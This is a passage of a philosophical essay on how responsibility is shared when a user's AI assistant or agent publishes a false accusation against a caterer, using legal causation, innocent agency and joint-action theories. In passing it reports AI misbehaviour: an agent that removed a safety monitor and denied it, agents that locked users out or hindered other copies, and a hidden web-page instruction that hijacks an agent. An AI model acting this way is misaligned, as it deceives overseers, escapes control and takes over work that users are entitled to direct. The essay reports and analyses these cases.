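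Frankfurt's theory covers bodily movements, so applying it to a newsletter extends it, but the coasting car is a helpful model for the use of an assistant. If Dana reads each paragraph as the agent writes it and can stop it with one key, she guides the work even if she never presses the key. If she has gone to bed, she isn't guiding it, even if there is a stop button. A company that advertises "human oversight" only because a stop button exists has supplied the means to intervene, but not the attention that Frankfurt's driver also has.

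In the drafting version, Dana did not guide the composition, but she did control the release, and she could have cut any sentence before she published the text. She couldn't see which sentence was false, but she could have found out by checking.

In the delegation version, she guided nothing between the instruction and the post, but she had some guidance before and after. She chose the instruction and the agent's access to her publishing account, and once she has seen the post, she can remove or correct it. Suppose cancellations worth $20,000 come in before she reads it, and she then leaves it up while another $40,000 follows. She could truthfully say that the first losses happened without her guidance. The later ones happened when she had seen the post and could have removed it. If she also had reason to doubt the claim, it would be hard to describe those later losses as the agent's doing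 alone.

The agent also makes adjustments. If the site rejects its first attempt to post, it may reformat the text and try again, which is the kind of compensation Frankfurt described. He thought that spiders act when they move their legs, so an agent does not need human intelligence to guide its behaviour. It is much harder to say whether the software guides these adjustments as a spider does, or merely undergoes them as a person undergoes the widening of a pupil. Even if it does guide them as a spider does, people could not shift their blame to it, any more than they could to a spider.

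Frankfurt's account explains better than Davidson's why the delegation version feels so different from the polishing version, but it is too narrow to be the whole test of responsibility. The driver with epilepsy was not guiding his car when it hit the cyclist, yet he was responsible for setting out.

### When a later act breaks the link

*Causation in the Law*, by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, gives the standard legal answer to how far responsibility reaches when a second person acts after the first. The "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person", who means to exploit the situation but is not working with the first person, normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. The Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) quotes this rule from *Kennedy (No 2)*, a 2007 House of Lords decision about a man who supplied a drug to someone who injected himself and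 died. The Lords held that the supplier in such a case is "never" guilty of manslaughter if the user is a fully informed and responsible adult.

The rule has exceptions for the young, for people who are not fully responsible for their actions, and for choices made under duress, deception or mistake. Judges recently had to decide how much a person must know for a choice to count as informed. Benjamin Field had pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher who changed his will in Field's favour. Farquhar died after drinking whisky and taking a sedative, and in 2019 a jury convicted Field of murder. The first appeal judges upheld the conviction, reasoning that Farquhar's choice to drink was not informed because he thought he was drinking with someone who would look after him. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal disagreed, because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky. In December, according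 to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a supplier's secret wish to kill does not by itself make the drinker's choice uninformed.

The Court of Appeal added that if Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, the case would have been a straightforward one of murder. Farquhar would then have been mistaken about what he was swallowing. Information about the act itself therefore matters more than information about a stranger's motives.

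The customers are the last people to act in Dana's case. They cancelled freely and deliberately, but they mistakenly believed there had been a conviction, so their choices do not break the link between the newsletter and the loss. They are more like a man who drinks from a glass without knowing it contains a sedative.

An assistant that is not a moral agent would not ordinarily break the link either. According to Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who defended the rule, a person who replaces an earlier wrongdoer as the responsible one must be of responsible age and sound mind, know fully what they are doing, and not be acting under pressure that the wrongdoer created. The rule expresses respect for people who can make choices and answer for them. When such a person steps in, responsibility can pass to them. If Dana's agent cannot bear responsibility, its choice to invent a conviction gives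 us no reason to reduce hers, however independently it worked. Engineers call such a system autonomous because it runs without supervision, but that does not make it a moral agent.

If an assistant became a moral agent, its informed decision to lie could relieve the user of responsibility, unless the two were acting together.

The link can still break in other ways. Hart and Honoré thought that a sufficiently abnormal event could break it without anyone choosing anything. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for both of their principles, abnormality and choice. If Dana had asked the agent to book the caterer for a birthday party and it had published an attack, the post would be more like an abnormal event than a consequence of her request. A human third party could also break the link. If a rival of the caterer had hidden an instruction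 in a web page and the agent had followed it, the rival's act would be free, deliberate and informed.

The same rule affects the responsibility of whoever supplied the assistant. In the polishing version, Dana knew that the accusation was false and chose to publish it, so the harm would ordinarily be attributed to her and not to the developer. In the drafting version, she did not know that the conviction was invented, so it was like the hidden sedative. She published freely and deliberately but without full information, so her decision doesn't clearly relieve those who acted before her of responsibility.

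### Is "free, deliberate and informed" the right test?

Courts have not always followed the rule. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, collects exceptions. In one case, a gunman used a hostage as a shield, and a police officer shot back and killed the hostage. The officer's shot was voluntary enough for a civil court to find negligence, but it did not relieve the gunman of responsibility for the death. In *Blaue*, a stabbing victim refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. Her refusal was deliberate, but her attacker was still held to have caused her death.

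The article's preferred principle, which comes from Feinberg, is that the more "expectable" a later person's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the causal link, whether or not it is voluntary. Feinberg also compared one person's influence on another to pulling a trigger. If the slightest touch makes the second person act, most of the explanation lies in that person, but if it took an enormous push, the act belongs partly to whoever pushed.

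In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over her former lover, who was left in constant pain with no prospect of recovery and eventually asked doctors in Belgium to end his life. His request was voluntary and carefully considered, so it seems to break the chain of causation under Hart and Honoré's formula. The article argues that it clearly did not under Feinberg's approach, because he had clung to life and chose death only because his injuries had ruined it. The jury convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent but not of murder.

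Feinberg's principle is easier to apply to an assistant because we don't first have to decide whether the assistant is free. We can ask how hard Dana pushed it. If she had written a long prompt demanding the most damaging story possible, and sent it again each time the agent returned something mild, the result would be largely hers. "Deal with" is a weaker push, so the model's training and settings explain more of the result. The instructions that the operator of Shambaugh's attacker describes were weaker still. But a weak push doesn't excuse someone who knows the agent is easily set off and takes advantage of it. If Dana had seen the agent invent accusations before, her three words would be enough to make her responsible.

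The Supreme Court's decision in Field's case leaves *Kennedy (No 2)* in force, so Feinberg's principle has not replaced the older rule in England. But Feinberg's principle is still the better guide to Dana's moral responsibility, because it allows for degrees. Hart and Honoré's formula can establish that the agent does not take Dana's place, but it doesn't distinguish a user who pressed the agent to act from one who barely directed it.

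Dana's instruction helped to cause the post, and nothing the agent does can change that, so talk of "breaking" a causal link can also mislead. In October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada said that negligence cases should stop using the term "legal causation", because whether a connection is close enough for liability is a normative question. The judges preferred the word "remoteness" (quoted in Plaxton 2026, *The dustbin of history?*). When we ask whether an assistant breaks the link, we are likewise asking whether it would be fair to hold Dana responsible for what the assistant did.

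### Acting through an innocent agent

Suppose a smuggler gives a courier a sealed parcel of heroin, says it contains books, and has the courier carry it across a border. The courier has committed no smuggling offence that requires knowledge of the drugs, and under the criminal-law doctrine of innocent agency, the smuggler counts as the person who brought them in. The doctrine also applies to an adult who sends a small child into a shop to steal. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* explains that English law treats a planner who uses an innocent agent as the principal offender, not merely an accessory.

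Like the printers in *Andrien*, the courier is a moral agent who serves as an instrument, in this case because the courier lacks a piece of knowledge.

Suppose Dana tells her AI agent to invent a conviction and publish it in the newsletter. She has published a lie whether the agent is a tool, like a printing press, or an innocent agent, meaning one that acts for her but cannot be guilty. Nobody has to settle which it is before deciding what she did. Innocent agency is a criminal-law doctrine and defamation is usually a civil wrong, so the doctrine applies to the newsletter only by analogy. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay make a similar point about AI in general, that the law can take account of a system's behaviour without making the system a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker quotes a line describing the AI as "the means of attribution, not its target".

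In the drafting version, the roles are reversed. Dana resembles the courier, since she passed a false claim to her readers without knowing it was false. But nobody fills the smuggler's role, because the assistant had no plan to ruin the caterer and could not be guilty of one. Help Net Security reports on a larger version of this problem, in which AI agents can now hire people through online platforms to deliver objects or photograph buildings. If an AI agent's plan is criminal and the workers know nothing about it, the workers are innocent agents, but the law cannot convict the planner.

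### The careless user

The strongest objection to relying on innocent agency is that the doctrine requires someone with a guilty mind. The smuggler intends to import heroin, and the law combines that intention with the courier's journey. A careless user has no such intention. *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent trades on inside information, attacks a competitor's computers or sets up a pyramid scheme. The user never intended a crime, and the post concludes that nobody is responsible for the one committed.

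The objection succeeds against the doctrine of innocent agency, because applying it here would mean that prosecutors could convict someone of deliberate fraud for typing a greedy but lawful instruction. The user may still be responsible for connecting an unsupervised agent to a bank account. That was their own act, and it may have been reckless whatever the agent did next. Similarly, we can blame someone for leaving a loaded gun in a playground without claiming that they shot anyone.

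Criminal law could be adapted to this. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) includes a targeted use of endangerment and recklessness in its scheme for criminal liability. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, a 2024 article, considers new endangerment offences alongside the doctrine of "permissible risk", which concerns the risks society tolerates for the sake of useful activities. An endangerment offence punishes a person for creating a danger, so a prosecutor would not have to show that the agent's fraud was the user's own act. But it could also catch users whose agents never hurt anyone. Civil courts can also hold users liable for negligence, which does not require intent.

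Between the smuggler and the careless user is the person who wants the harm and leaves the method open. Lawyers say that intended consequences are never too remote, meaning that an offender is still responsible if the victim dies in a surprising way. *Novus Actus and Beyond* gives a good reason for this. We normally excuse people for results they could not foresee, because those results gave them no reason to hold back, but someone who is trying to kill already has a reason to stop, however the death comes about. The article limits the rule to serious attempts. A man who suggests a cruise to his rich uncle in the hope that the ship will sink has made no such attempt, so he hasn't killed his uncle if it does sink.

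Dana's instruction was more than a hopeful suggestion, since the agent could act on it. But the article's argument applies only where bringing about the result is itself a crime. It is legal to want a caterer to lose customers, and even to cause the loss, as restaurant critics do with honest reviews. Dana's hostility therefore doesn't turn every lie the agent might tell into her own act, though it made some harm easy to foresee.

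### What Dana did in each version

| Test | Polishing version | Drafting version | Delegation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was publishing the false claim her act? | Yes, and intentional | Yes, but not intentional as a falsehood | Disputed, though giving the instruction was her act |
| Did events follow her plan? | Yes | Only in part, since she did not plan to print a falsehood | She had hardly any plan |
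| What did she guide? | The claim and its release | The release | The instruction and access beforehand, and whether the post stayed up once she saw it |
| Did the assistant's part break the link? | No | No | Ordinarily not, unless its behaviour was wholly abnormal |
| Does innocent agency apply? | Dana needs no intermediary, since she published the lie herself | No, because she did not intend a false claim | Only if she intended the agent to publish a lie |

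All the tests give the same result for the polishing version. Dana lied, and she is as responsible for the lie as if she had used a typewriter.

In the drafting version, she published a false accusation without meaning to, so her only excuse is ignorance. Ignorance would have excused her to the same extent if a friend had given her the same profile.

The tests give different answers in the delegation version. Davidson's account leaves open whether Dana harmed the caterer or only caused something else to do so, and on Frankfurt's account she guided nothing while the agent worked. But under the intervening-act rule, she has no one to pass the responsibility to. She certainly directed an agent with publishing access against a named person, and that is the act to judge her by. If she meant the agent to lie, the lie is her own act, but if she only wanted the caterer dealt with, she is to blame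 for the risk she took.

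## Whether user and assistant act together

Dana might object that she did not act alone. If two friends gouge a wall while carrying a sofa upstairs together, both are responsible for the damage. If Dana and her assistant produced the profile together in that sense, the assistant might share some of the responsibility as her partner. For this to be true, the assistant would have to be an agent and act with Dana, not merely for her.

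### Is the assistant an agent?

Christian List and Philip Pettit, who wrote about whether groups such as companies can be agents, set three conditions for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are in its environment, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to act on both to change the environment when the two do not match.

These conditions are easy to meet. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, argues that even the Go program AlphaGo Zero probably meets them. It represents the board position, has the goal of reaching a winning position, and chooses moves that tend to lead there. Köhler assumes functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a goal because of what it does in the system, whether the system is made of neurons or computer chips.

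On this account, the system in the delegation version is an agent too. It stores what it has learned about the caterer, works towards an outcome, and tries another route if the newsletter site rejects its first post. The assistant in the polishing version is a weaker candidate for agency. It represents Dana's draft and returns a better one, but then it stops, and it does nothing further if she closes the window. The same model could be running in both versions, so whether a system is an agent may depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself.

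A sceptic could reply that the model has no goals and only produces the text that somebody with a goal would produce. We can test this by putting obstacles in the model's way. If it keeps finding new routes to the same result, a functionalist will say that it has a goal, because imitating a goal this well amounts to having one.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed different criteria in 2004. An agent is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without an immediate outside stimulus, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. Any chatbot is interactive. An ordinary chatbot is barely autonomous, since it does nothing between messages, while an AI agent may take hundreds of steps after a single instruction. Adaptability is harder to judge because the numbers a model learned in training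 usually stay fixed while people use it, but many assistants save notes about earlier conversations, which change how they respond later. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could even rewrite the file that defined its character.

Floridi and Sanders thought that whether a system is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which features of the system an observer takes into account. Dana might say that her assistant, which has a memory, has learned that she likes short paragraphs, while an engineer might say that a fixed program has received a longer input. If both descriptions are correct, being an agent in this sense can't settle much about blame, and Floridi and Sanders didn't think it could. They held that an artificial agent could be a source of harm without being responsible for it, and that people might correct the agent or switch it off.

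Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, sets a much higher standard. She argues that agency requires forethought, intention, and the ability to regulate and reflect on one's own conduct, and that machines currently lack these abilities. The claim about forethought is hard to defend for systems that write a plan, carry it out over several hours and revise it when a step fails. The claim about self-reflection is stronger because, as Keshet's argument suggests, a model can produce a fluent criticism of its own work without committing itself to anything. But a standard that requires self-reflection probably excludes dogs as well. Margaryan's definition of an agent is close to that of a moral agent, while Köhler needs only a minimal one. They can define "agent" differently and still agree that only the humans are responsible.

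### Nyholm's bank robbery

Even if the assistant is an agent, it may not be a partner. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that machines such as self-driving cars are partners, and that recognising this removes much of the worry about responsibility gaps. Philosophers who find gaps tend to describe these machines as acting on their own, and he thinks this exaggerates their independence.

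Nyholm ranks kinds of agency by how advanced they are. Pettit's imagined robot, which searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket, has the simplest kind. An agent is more advanced if it also follows rules, and more advanced still if it defers to a supervisor who can stop it or take over. Responsible agency requires the ability to understand criticism and to defend one's conduct or change it. A self-driving car heads for a destination, obeys traffic rules and defers to a human supervisor, but it can't debate its reasons. Nyholm therefore attributes supervised agency to it, but not responsible agency.

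Nyholm then asks who started the activity. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. But if the parent tells the child to rake the leaves and watches to make sure it's done well, he thinks they are raking together, even though the child does most of the work. The passenger, not the car, decides to go to the grocery store, so the car is like the child raking the leaves.

Nyholm considers who is responsible in such a partnership by imagining an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible. By the same reasoning, a driver who supervises a car on autopilot is responsible for how it drives. If engineers monitor the car and keep updating its software as they see fit, they are responsible.

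Nyholm models these two cases on crashes from 2016. Google accepted some responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus. After a man died in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said the customer was always in control and responsible.

For harder cases, Nyholm suggests asking who was supervising the machine, who could stop it, whose preferences it followed, who could best observe it, and who understood at least roughly how it worked. Dana gave her agent a goal and could have stopped it, but the deployer and developer shaped how it pursued goals and understood it better than she did. Nyholm describes a similar division for a privately owned car that its manufacturer keeps updating, where the traveller sets the goal and the company determines how the car achieves it.

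But Nyholm's argument depends on supervision, and there is hardly any in the delegation version, where Dana gave the agent its task and left it alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions a more troubling case from October, in which OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An agent that removes its monitor is not deferring to a supervisor. Nyholm accepts that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of a machine, and limits his argument to machines that people can at least stop.

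### Sharing an intention

Köhler agrees that these machines have supervised agency, and that Nyholm holds the right people responsible. The two disagree about whether supervision makes the machine a partner. Two strangers who happen to walk next to each other are not going for a walk together, because they lack the shared intention that all the main theories of joint action require.

The theories differ about what a shared intention is. John Searle treats it as a basic biological phenomenon, which rules out machines from the start. Köhler thinks that Michael Bratman's theory gives Nyholm the best chance, because it requires only individual intentions that are connected in the right way. On Bratman's theory, two agents share an intention to write a profile if and only if they meet these conditions:

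1. Each of them intends that they write the profile.
2. Each intends that they write it because of both of these intentions and in accordance with them, using subplans that mesh.
3. The first two conditions are common knowledge between them.

Two people's subplans mesh if there is some way to do the shared activity that fits both subplans. If one friend wants to carry the sofa up the front stairs and the other doesn't care which stairs they use, their subplans mesh. If the other friend insists on the back stairs, their subplans don't mesh unless one of them changes plans.

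Köhler objects that a self-driving car can do its job without meeting the first condition. The passenger may intend only to use the car to get home, while the car's goal is to reach an address, so neither has to intend that the two of them drive there together.

Nyholm could answer that he means a partnership in which one side gives the orders. Scott Shapiro extends Bratman's conditions to such partnerships. On his account, the person in authority intends the subordinate to adopt the orders as subplans, the subordinate intends to do this, and both know it. But Shapiro still requires the shared intention as well, so the car fails his conditions too.

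### A better candidate than a car

An AI assistant can coordinate with its user much more than a car can with its driver. Suppose Dana spends an afternoon working with one. It proposes an outline for the profile, asks whether she has read the caterer's inspection reports, moves the section on prices when she objects to its placement, and points out that two of her paragraphs contradict each other. From the outside, this looks a lot like working with a colleague.

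Bratman thinks of intentions as parts of plans. They persist, prompt us to work out how to carry them out, and rule out options that conflict with them. When an assistant writes a plan and works from it, the plan functions at least partly as an intention in this sense. But the plan's goal may be only that Dana gets a good profile. That goal would explain everything the assistant did that afternoon, even if the assistant had no intention about what the two of them do.

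A tutoring program is more likely to meet the first condition. If its goal is for it and the student to solve a problem together, it fails when it solves the problem alone. Dana's assistant, by contrast, could have succeeded by writing the whole profile alone. Dana may not meet the condition either. If all she wants is a finished article by six o'clock, she is using the assistant the way the passenger uses the car.

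The second condition is harder to judge. The assistant adjusts to Dana much more than she adjusts to it, but Shapiro's version allows for that, and a good assistant behaves very much like the subordinate he describes. A bad assistant, such as the design agent that undid people's changes because it could not tell them from its own, does not fit its subplans to theirs.

Whether they meet the third condition, common knowledge of a shared intention, depends partly on what Dana believes. If she regards the assistant as an elaborate spellchecker, she doesn't believe that it intends anything, so they don't meet the condition even if it does. A user who thinks of the assistant as a friend may believe that they share an intention, but if the belief is false, it isn't knowledge.

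Köhler doesn't rule out that some AI system could meet all of Bratman's conditions, and the assistant in this long afternoon comes fairly close. The assistant in the drafting version, which gets a single request from Dana, does not. Even in the best case, she and the assistant would share only an intention to write a critical profile. She did not intend for them to publish an invented conviction, so the lie would not be part of their joint plan. Similarly, if one of the friends steals a watch while they carry the sofa upstairs, the theft is not part of what they are doing together.

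### Why Gilbert's theory excludes the assistant

In Margaret Gilbert's theory, people who share an intention are committed to each other. Each owes it to the other to do their part and is entitled to the same in return. If you and I are walking together and I turn down a side street without a word, you have grounds for complaint that a stranger walking next to me would not have.

Gilbert does not think these obligations are moral, but Köhler argues that they resemble moral obligations closely enough that only a being with the abilities of a moral agent can have them. For instance, people who break them are open to criticism. Dana and an assistant that is at most a minimal agent therefore can't owe each other their parts of the work. If she closes her laptop halfway through the profile, she hasn't let anybody down. The assistant could generate the sentence "You said you would send me the inspection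 reports", but that would not give it a claim on her.

Gilbert's theory may be too demanding as an account of acting together. Two toddlers can build a tower of blocks together, and it is odd to say that they can't because neither is capable of obligations. Bratman's theory has a similar problem, since it requires common knowledge, which two-year-olds may not have. Margaryan's article includes a similar requirement, that collaborators must have comparable capacities for intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. This is also too strict for ordinary cooperation, because parents garden with their children. But both Gilbert's and Margaryan's requirements are sensible for deciding who can share the blame, because a partner who owes nothing to anyone can't take any of it.

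### The police dog

Köhler proposes instead that an AI system, like a guard dog, is an agent people use as an instrument. When a police dog bites a bystander, we can work out who is responsible by asking whether the people who trained and handled the dog did what they should have done, without a theory of partnership. Köhler thinks this also explains the bank robbery, in which the adult is responsible for using the child as an instrument.

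People who train police dogs must prepare them properly for the work, make sure that handlers can control them, reduce the danger, and warn buyers about the danger that remains. They must also take reasonable steps to check that they have done all this. Handlers must not set a dog on innocent people. They must know the risks, use the dog only for work it is trained to do, and avoid treating it in ways that make it more dangerous.

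Köhler derives similar norms for AI. In Dana's case, the developer should have found out how often its model invents facts about real people, tried to reduce the problem, and warned users about the remaining risk. If the developer had warned users not to rely on the model for criminal records, Dana used it for a task it was unfit for. In the delegation version, she also let the model act unsupervised, which is comparable to sending a dog out without a handler.

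Nyholm and Köhler reach the same verdicts on the cases they discuss, but Köhler's explanation works better for delegation. Nyholm's explanation requires someone who is actually supervising the machine, whereas Köhler's relies on norms for using an instrument, which also apply to a person who should have supervised it and didn't.

Köhler argues that the norms for AI should be stricter than those for animals because developers and users have more control over a machine and users can better assess its risks. This was more plausible for the systems of 2020. A handler can watch a dog for a week and learn what provokes it, but Dana has no comparable way to learn when a language model will invent a conviction. A better reason to be strict with developers is that a badly trained model can repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations, whereas a badly trained dog can only bite people near it.

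Under these norms, it makes no difference whether the instrument is an agent. Köhler compares using a dog with using a machine that behaves randomly, each with a 5% chance of hurting a bystander, and finds no moral difference.

Unpredictability doesn't excuse the user, just as it didn't excuse the driver with epilepsy. If a system is reliable but not perfect, responsibility depends on how likely the harm was, how bad it was, and whether everyone took due care. If everyone did, Köhler regards the harm as an accident for which nobody is responsible, and denies that this leaves a responsibility gap. That seems right about blame, though Kiener would still expect people to answer for the harm.

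### Agency in the network

Nyholm and Köhler start with separate agents and ask how they are related. Some sociologists think this is the wrong place to start. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, discuss a composite case about Noah, a boy whose careful handwashing during the pandemic became a compulsion. He tries out a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance. It gently signals when his stress rises, so that he can use what he learned in therapy before the urge takes over.

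Kropp and Renner argue that nobody in this case acts independently. Noah relies on the wristband to detect his stress, and his therapists rely on data processing they only partly understand. The wristband may adjust its own thresholds as it collects more data. Noah's handwashing has become largely automatic, and the wristband is supposed to help him make conscious decisions again, so we cannot simply contrast a free human with a mechanical device. Kropp and Renner conclude that agency emerges from the whole network of people and devices, and that we cannot attribute responsibility to separate actors.

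They call this "co-agency", but in a looser sense than the one that applies to Dana's case. A device can take part in co-agency in their sense by shaping what people do, even if it doesn't affect how much blame anyone deserves.

They also borrow a distinction from the sociologist Bruno Latour between an intermediary, which passes something on without changing it, and a mediator, which transforms what it carries. This distinction closely matches the one between the printers and the programmers in the copyright cases.

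The obvious objection is that if responsibility belongs to the network, the caterer has nobody in particular to blame. Kropp and Renner see the danger themselves. Therapists, technicians and families may each assume that someone else has taken responsibility. They respond with seven guidelines for the people who build and run such networks:

- Keep the design explainable and open to revision.
- Consider how a local solution might spread to other settings.
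- Check what changes when the system moves to a new context, such as from a research server to a commercial cloud.
- Keep validating the data and models, because a signal can have several causes.
- Look for unintended consequences, including dependence on the device.
- Take precautions against errors that spread through the network.
- Examine which human abilities the design supports or restricts.

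These might prevent some harm, but they don't identify who should answer for it afterwards. Kropp and Renner do not claim to settle how to organise responsibility.

Their conclusion is also stronger than their argument supports. Kropp and Renner are right that no formula can divide responsibility between people and technology in advance, but it doesn't follow that nobody in particular is responsible once we know what happened. A bank robbery depends on a getaway car, a road and the bank's opening hours, and we can still identify the robber. Kropp and Renner themselves single people out when they note that someone other than the AI always authorises its introduction. One of their reasons for not delegating responsibility to AI is that humans can deliberately change technology while technology can't change itself, which is doubtful now that some agents can rewrite their own instructions. The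 point about authorisation still applies to Dana, who connected the agent to her publishing account.

A relational account can also consider individuals. *Behind the Paper*, a post about a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, recommends judging an arrangement by how much initiative the system takes, how far its decisions extend, who oversees it, and who is accountable for the results. In the delegation version, the agent had a great deal of initiative, almost unlimited scope, and no oversight. If Dana had been an employee following her newsletter company's normal procedure, these facts would be a good reason to blame the managers who approved that procedure.

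### What a refusal shows

An assistant, unlike a typewriter, can decline to write the profile, but that alone doesn't make it more than an instrument. A person who can refuse has a say in what happens, but a horse can refuse to jump a fence and still be its rider's instrument, and a cash machine can reject a card without being an agent at all.

Refusals can also come from outside the model, as when a separate filter blocks a request before the model answers it. When the model itself refuses, the refusal reflects training that the developer can change. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, from August 2025, describes such a change. Under the older approach, a model learned to comply with a request or refuse it. The newer training is based on whether the answer itself is safe, which helps with ambiguous questions, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, where the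 person asking might be planning a display or building a bomb.

An assistant's refusals would be better evidence of moral agency if they depended on morally relevant differences between requests. Suppose the assistant refuses to invent a conviction for the caterer but helps Dana report a real one, however she words the request. It would be responding to the difference between truth and slander, which a filter for the word "convicted" cannot do. This would show that the assistant can recognise a moral reason, but it would not show that it can be held responsible for ignoring one.

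Current AI systems do not refuse dangerous requests reliably enough for refusal to be a dependable safeguard. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on a test in which researchers repeatedly asked three AI systems to carry out five dangerous tasks with real robot arms. In 300 trials, the systems explicitly refused only 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one system rejecting one task. This count doesn't show how many of the tasks the arms completed.

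*AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) collects reports of AI systems that went beyond refusing and locked people out of their own computers, or left notes to stop other copies of the agent from finishing a task. It argues that an AI system should just stop and tell the user, and leave it to the provider to ban an account or call the authorities. If Dana's agent locked her out of her newsletter, it would seem less like a tool and more like an opponent. But on Köhler's norms this would mainly count against the developer, which should have made sure that users could control the agent.

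Refusals matter more for the information they give the user. If the assistant declines to mention a conviction because it can find no record of one, and Dana rewords her request until it complies, she can no longer say that she had no reason to doubt the claim. A lack of objection from the assistant, however, would not have confirmed the claim.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have written down how they want their models to respond to requests that could lead to harm. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models.

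Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgment than for what a person explicitly asked it to do. It also generally considers harm that Claude causes directly worse than harm that occurs through someone else's free choice. The company points out that we judge people similarly. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments without being asked is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. The emphasis on free choice resembles Hart and Honoré's rule about later acts, although Anthropic applies it to a machine's conduct.

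Anthropic also addresses cases in which Claude helps with only part of a task. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, reads the rule as requiring Claude to be open about holding back, and thinks people should follow it too. If Dana's assistant silently left out a claim it could not confirm, she might add it back without knowing there was a problem.

OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to what people intend. An instruction to "deal with" a caterer creates such a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the Spec's five core values is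 minimising harm, which includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new version of the spec with the old one. OpenAI now distinguishes risks from third-party manipulation, from the model's own failures, and from harmful instructions. It has also added that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action or achieving it indirectly. For example, if Dana's agent were prohibited from publishing false accusations, it could not have a second agent publish one.

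| Version | How Anthropic's distinctions apply | Source of the risk in OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Dana asked for the edit, and she chose to publish the lie | Harmful instructions from the user |
| Drafting | Nobody asked for a false claim, but Dana published it | A failure that originated with the model |
| Delegation | Nobody asked for a false claim, and the agent published it | A failure that originated with the model, perhaps after a harmful instruction |

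Anthropic's standard is therefore strictest for the delegation version, where Dana had the least control. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI no longer separates misaligned goals from errors in carrying out a task, and the caterer's case shows why the distinction is worth keeping. An agent that invents a conviction because it would be an effective way to hurt the caterer has a much more worrying fault than one that confuses the caterer with someone of the same name, even though the published words might be identical.

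OpenAI wants its model to work under direction, not as an equal partner. The company sets the boundaries, the businesses that build applications direct the model within them, and users direct its work within the limits set by both. At least on paper, this is close to Shapiro's partnership under authority. The model may suggest that a user will regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as the decision itself. On this approach, Dana's agent should have asked whether she really wanted to publish an attack and left the choice to her.

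None of this makes the models moral agents. Anthropic uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because it expects Claude's training to lead it to reason with human concepts. Anthropic also warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The documents are better evidence about the developers than about the models. A company that has written rules for harm nobody asked for can't easily claim that it never foresaw such harm. But the rules don't show whether it took enough care to prevent that harm, which depends on how it trained and tested its models.

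### What partnership would mean for Dana

Even if Dana and her assistant did write the profile together, on Bratman's theory, that would not make the assistant a co-agent in the sense that affects her share of the responsibility. It could plan with her and adjust to her and still, like the child in the bank, be unable to bear any blame.

Partnership might even make Dana more responsible, because saying "we wrote it together" connects her to the sentence she most wants to disown. People who take part in a joint plan can be responsible for what their partners do to carry it out. A getaway driver who never enters the bank, for example, is still one of the robbers. If Dana and the agent had planned to ruin the caterer with whatever story would work, she could not treat the invented conviction as the agent's own idea.

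A human partner could also be to blame without necessarily reducing Dana's blame, but working with one might have given her a better excuse. Suppose a freelance writer had invented the conviction and sent her the profile. If he had written for her for ten years without a serious mistake, she might reasonably have trusted him on a minor fact, partly because he knew that a lie could end his career. The assistant has no career to lose, so Dana had less reason to take its word.

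## Whether the assistant is part of the user's mind

People who use an assistant all day sometimes say that they think with it. If that were literally true of Dana, the assistant would have been part of her mind rather than a partner when the profile took shape. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, gave the best-known argument that a mind can include objects outside the body.

### Otto's notebook

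Their argument starts with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her head, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or find and press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so they are using it to think. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. We would probably count the implant's work as part of her thinking, and they see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside her skull. Under their parity principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily count as thinking if it happened inside.

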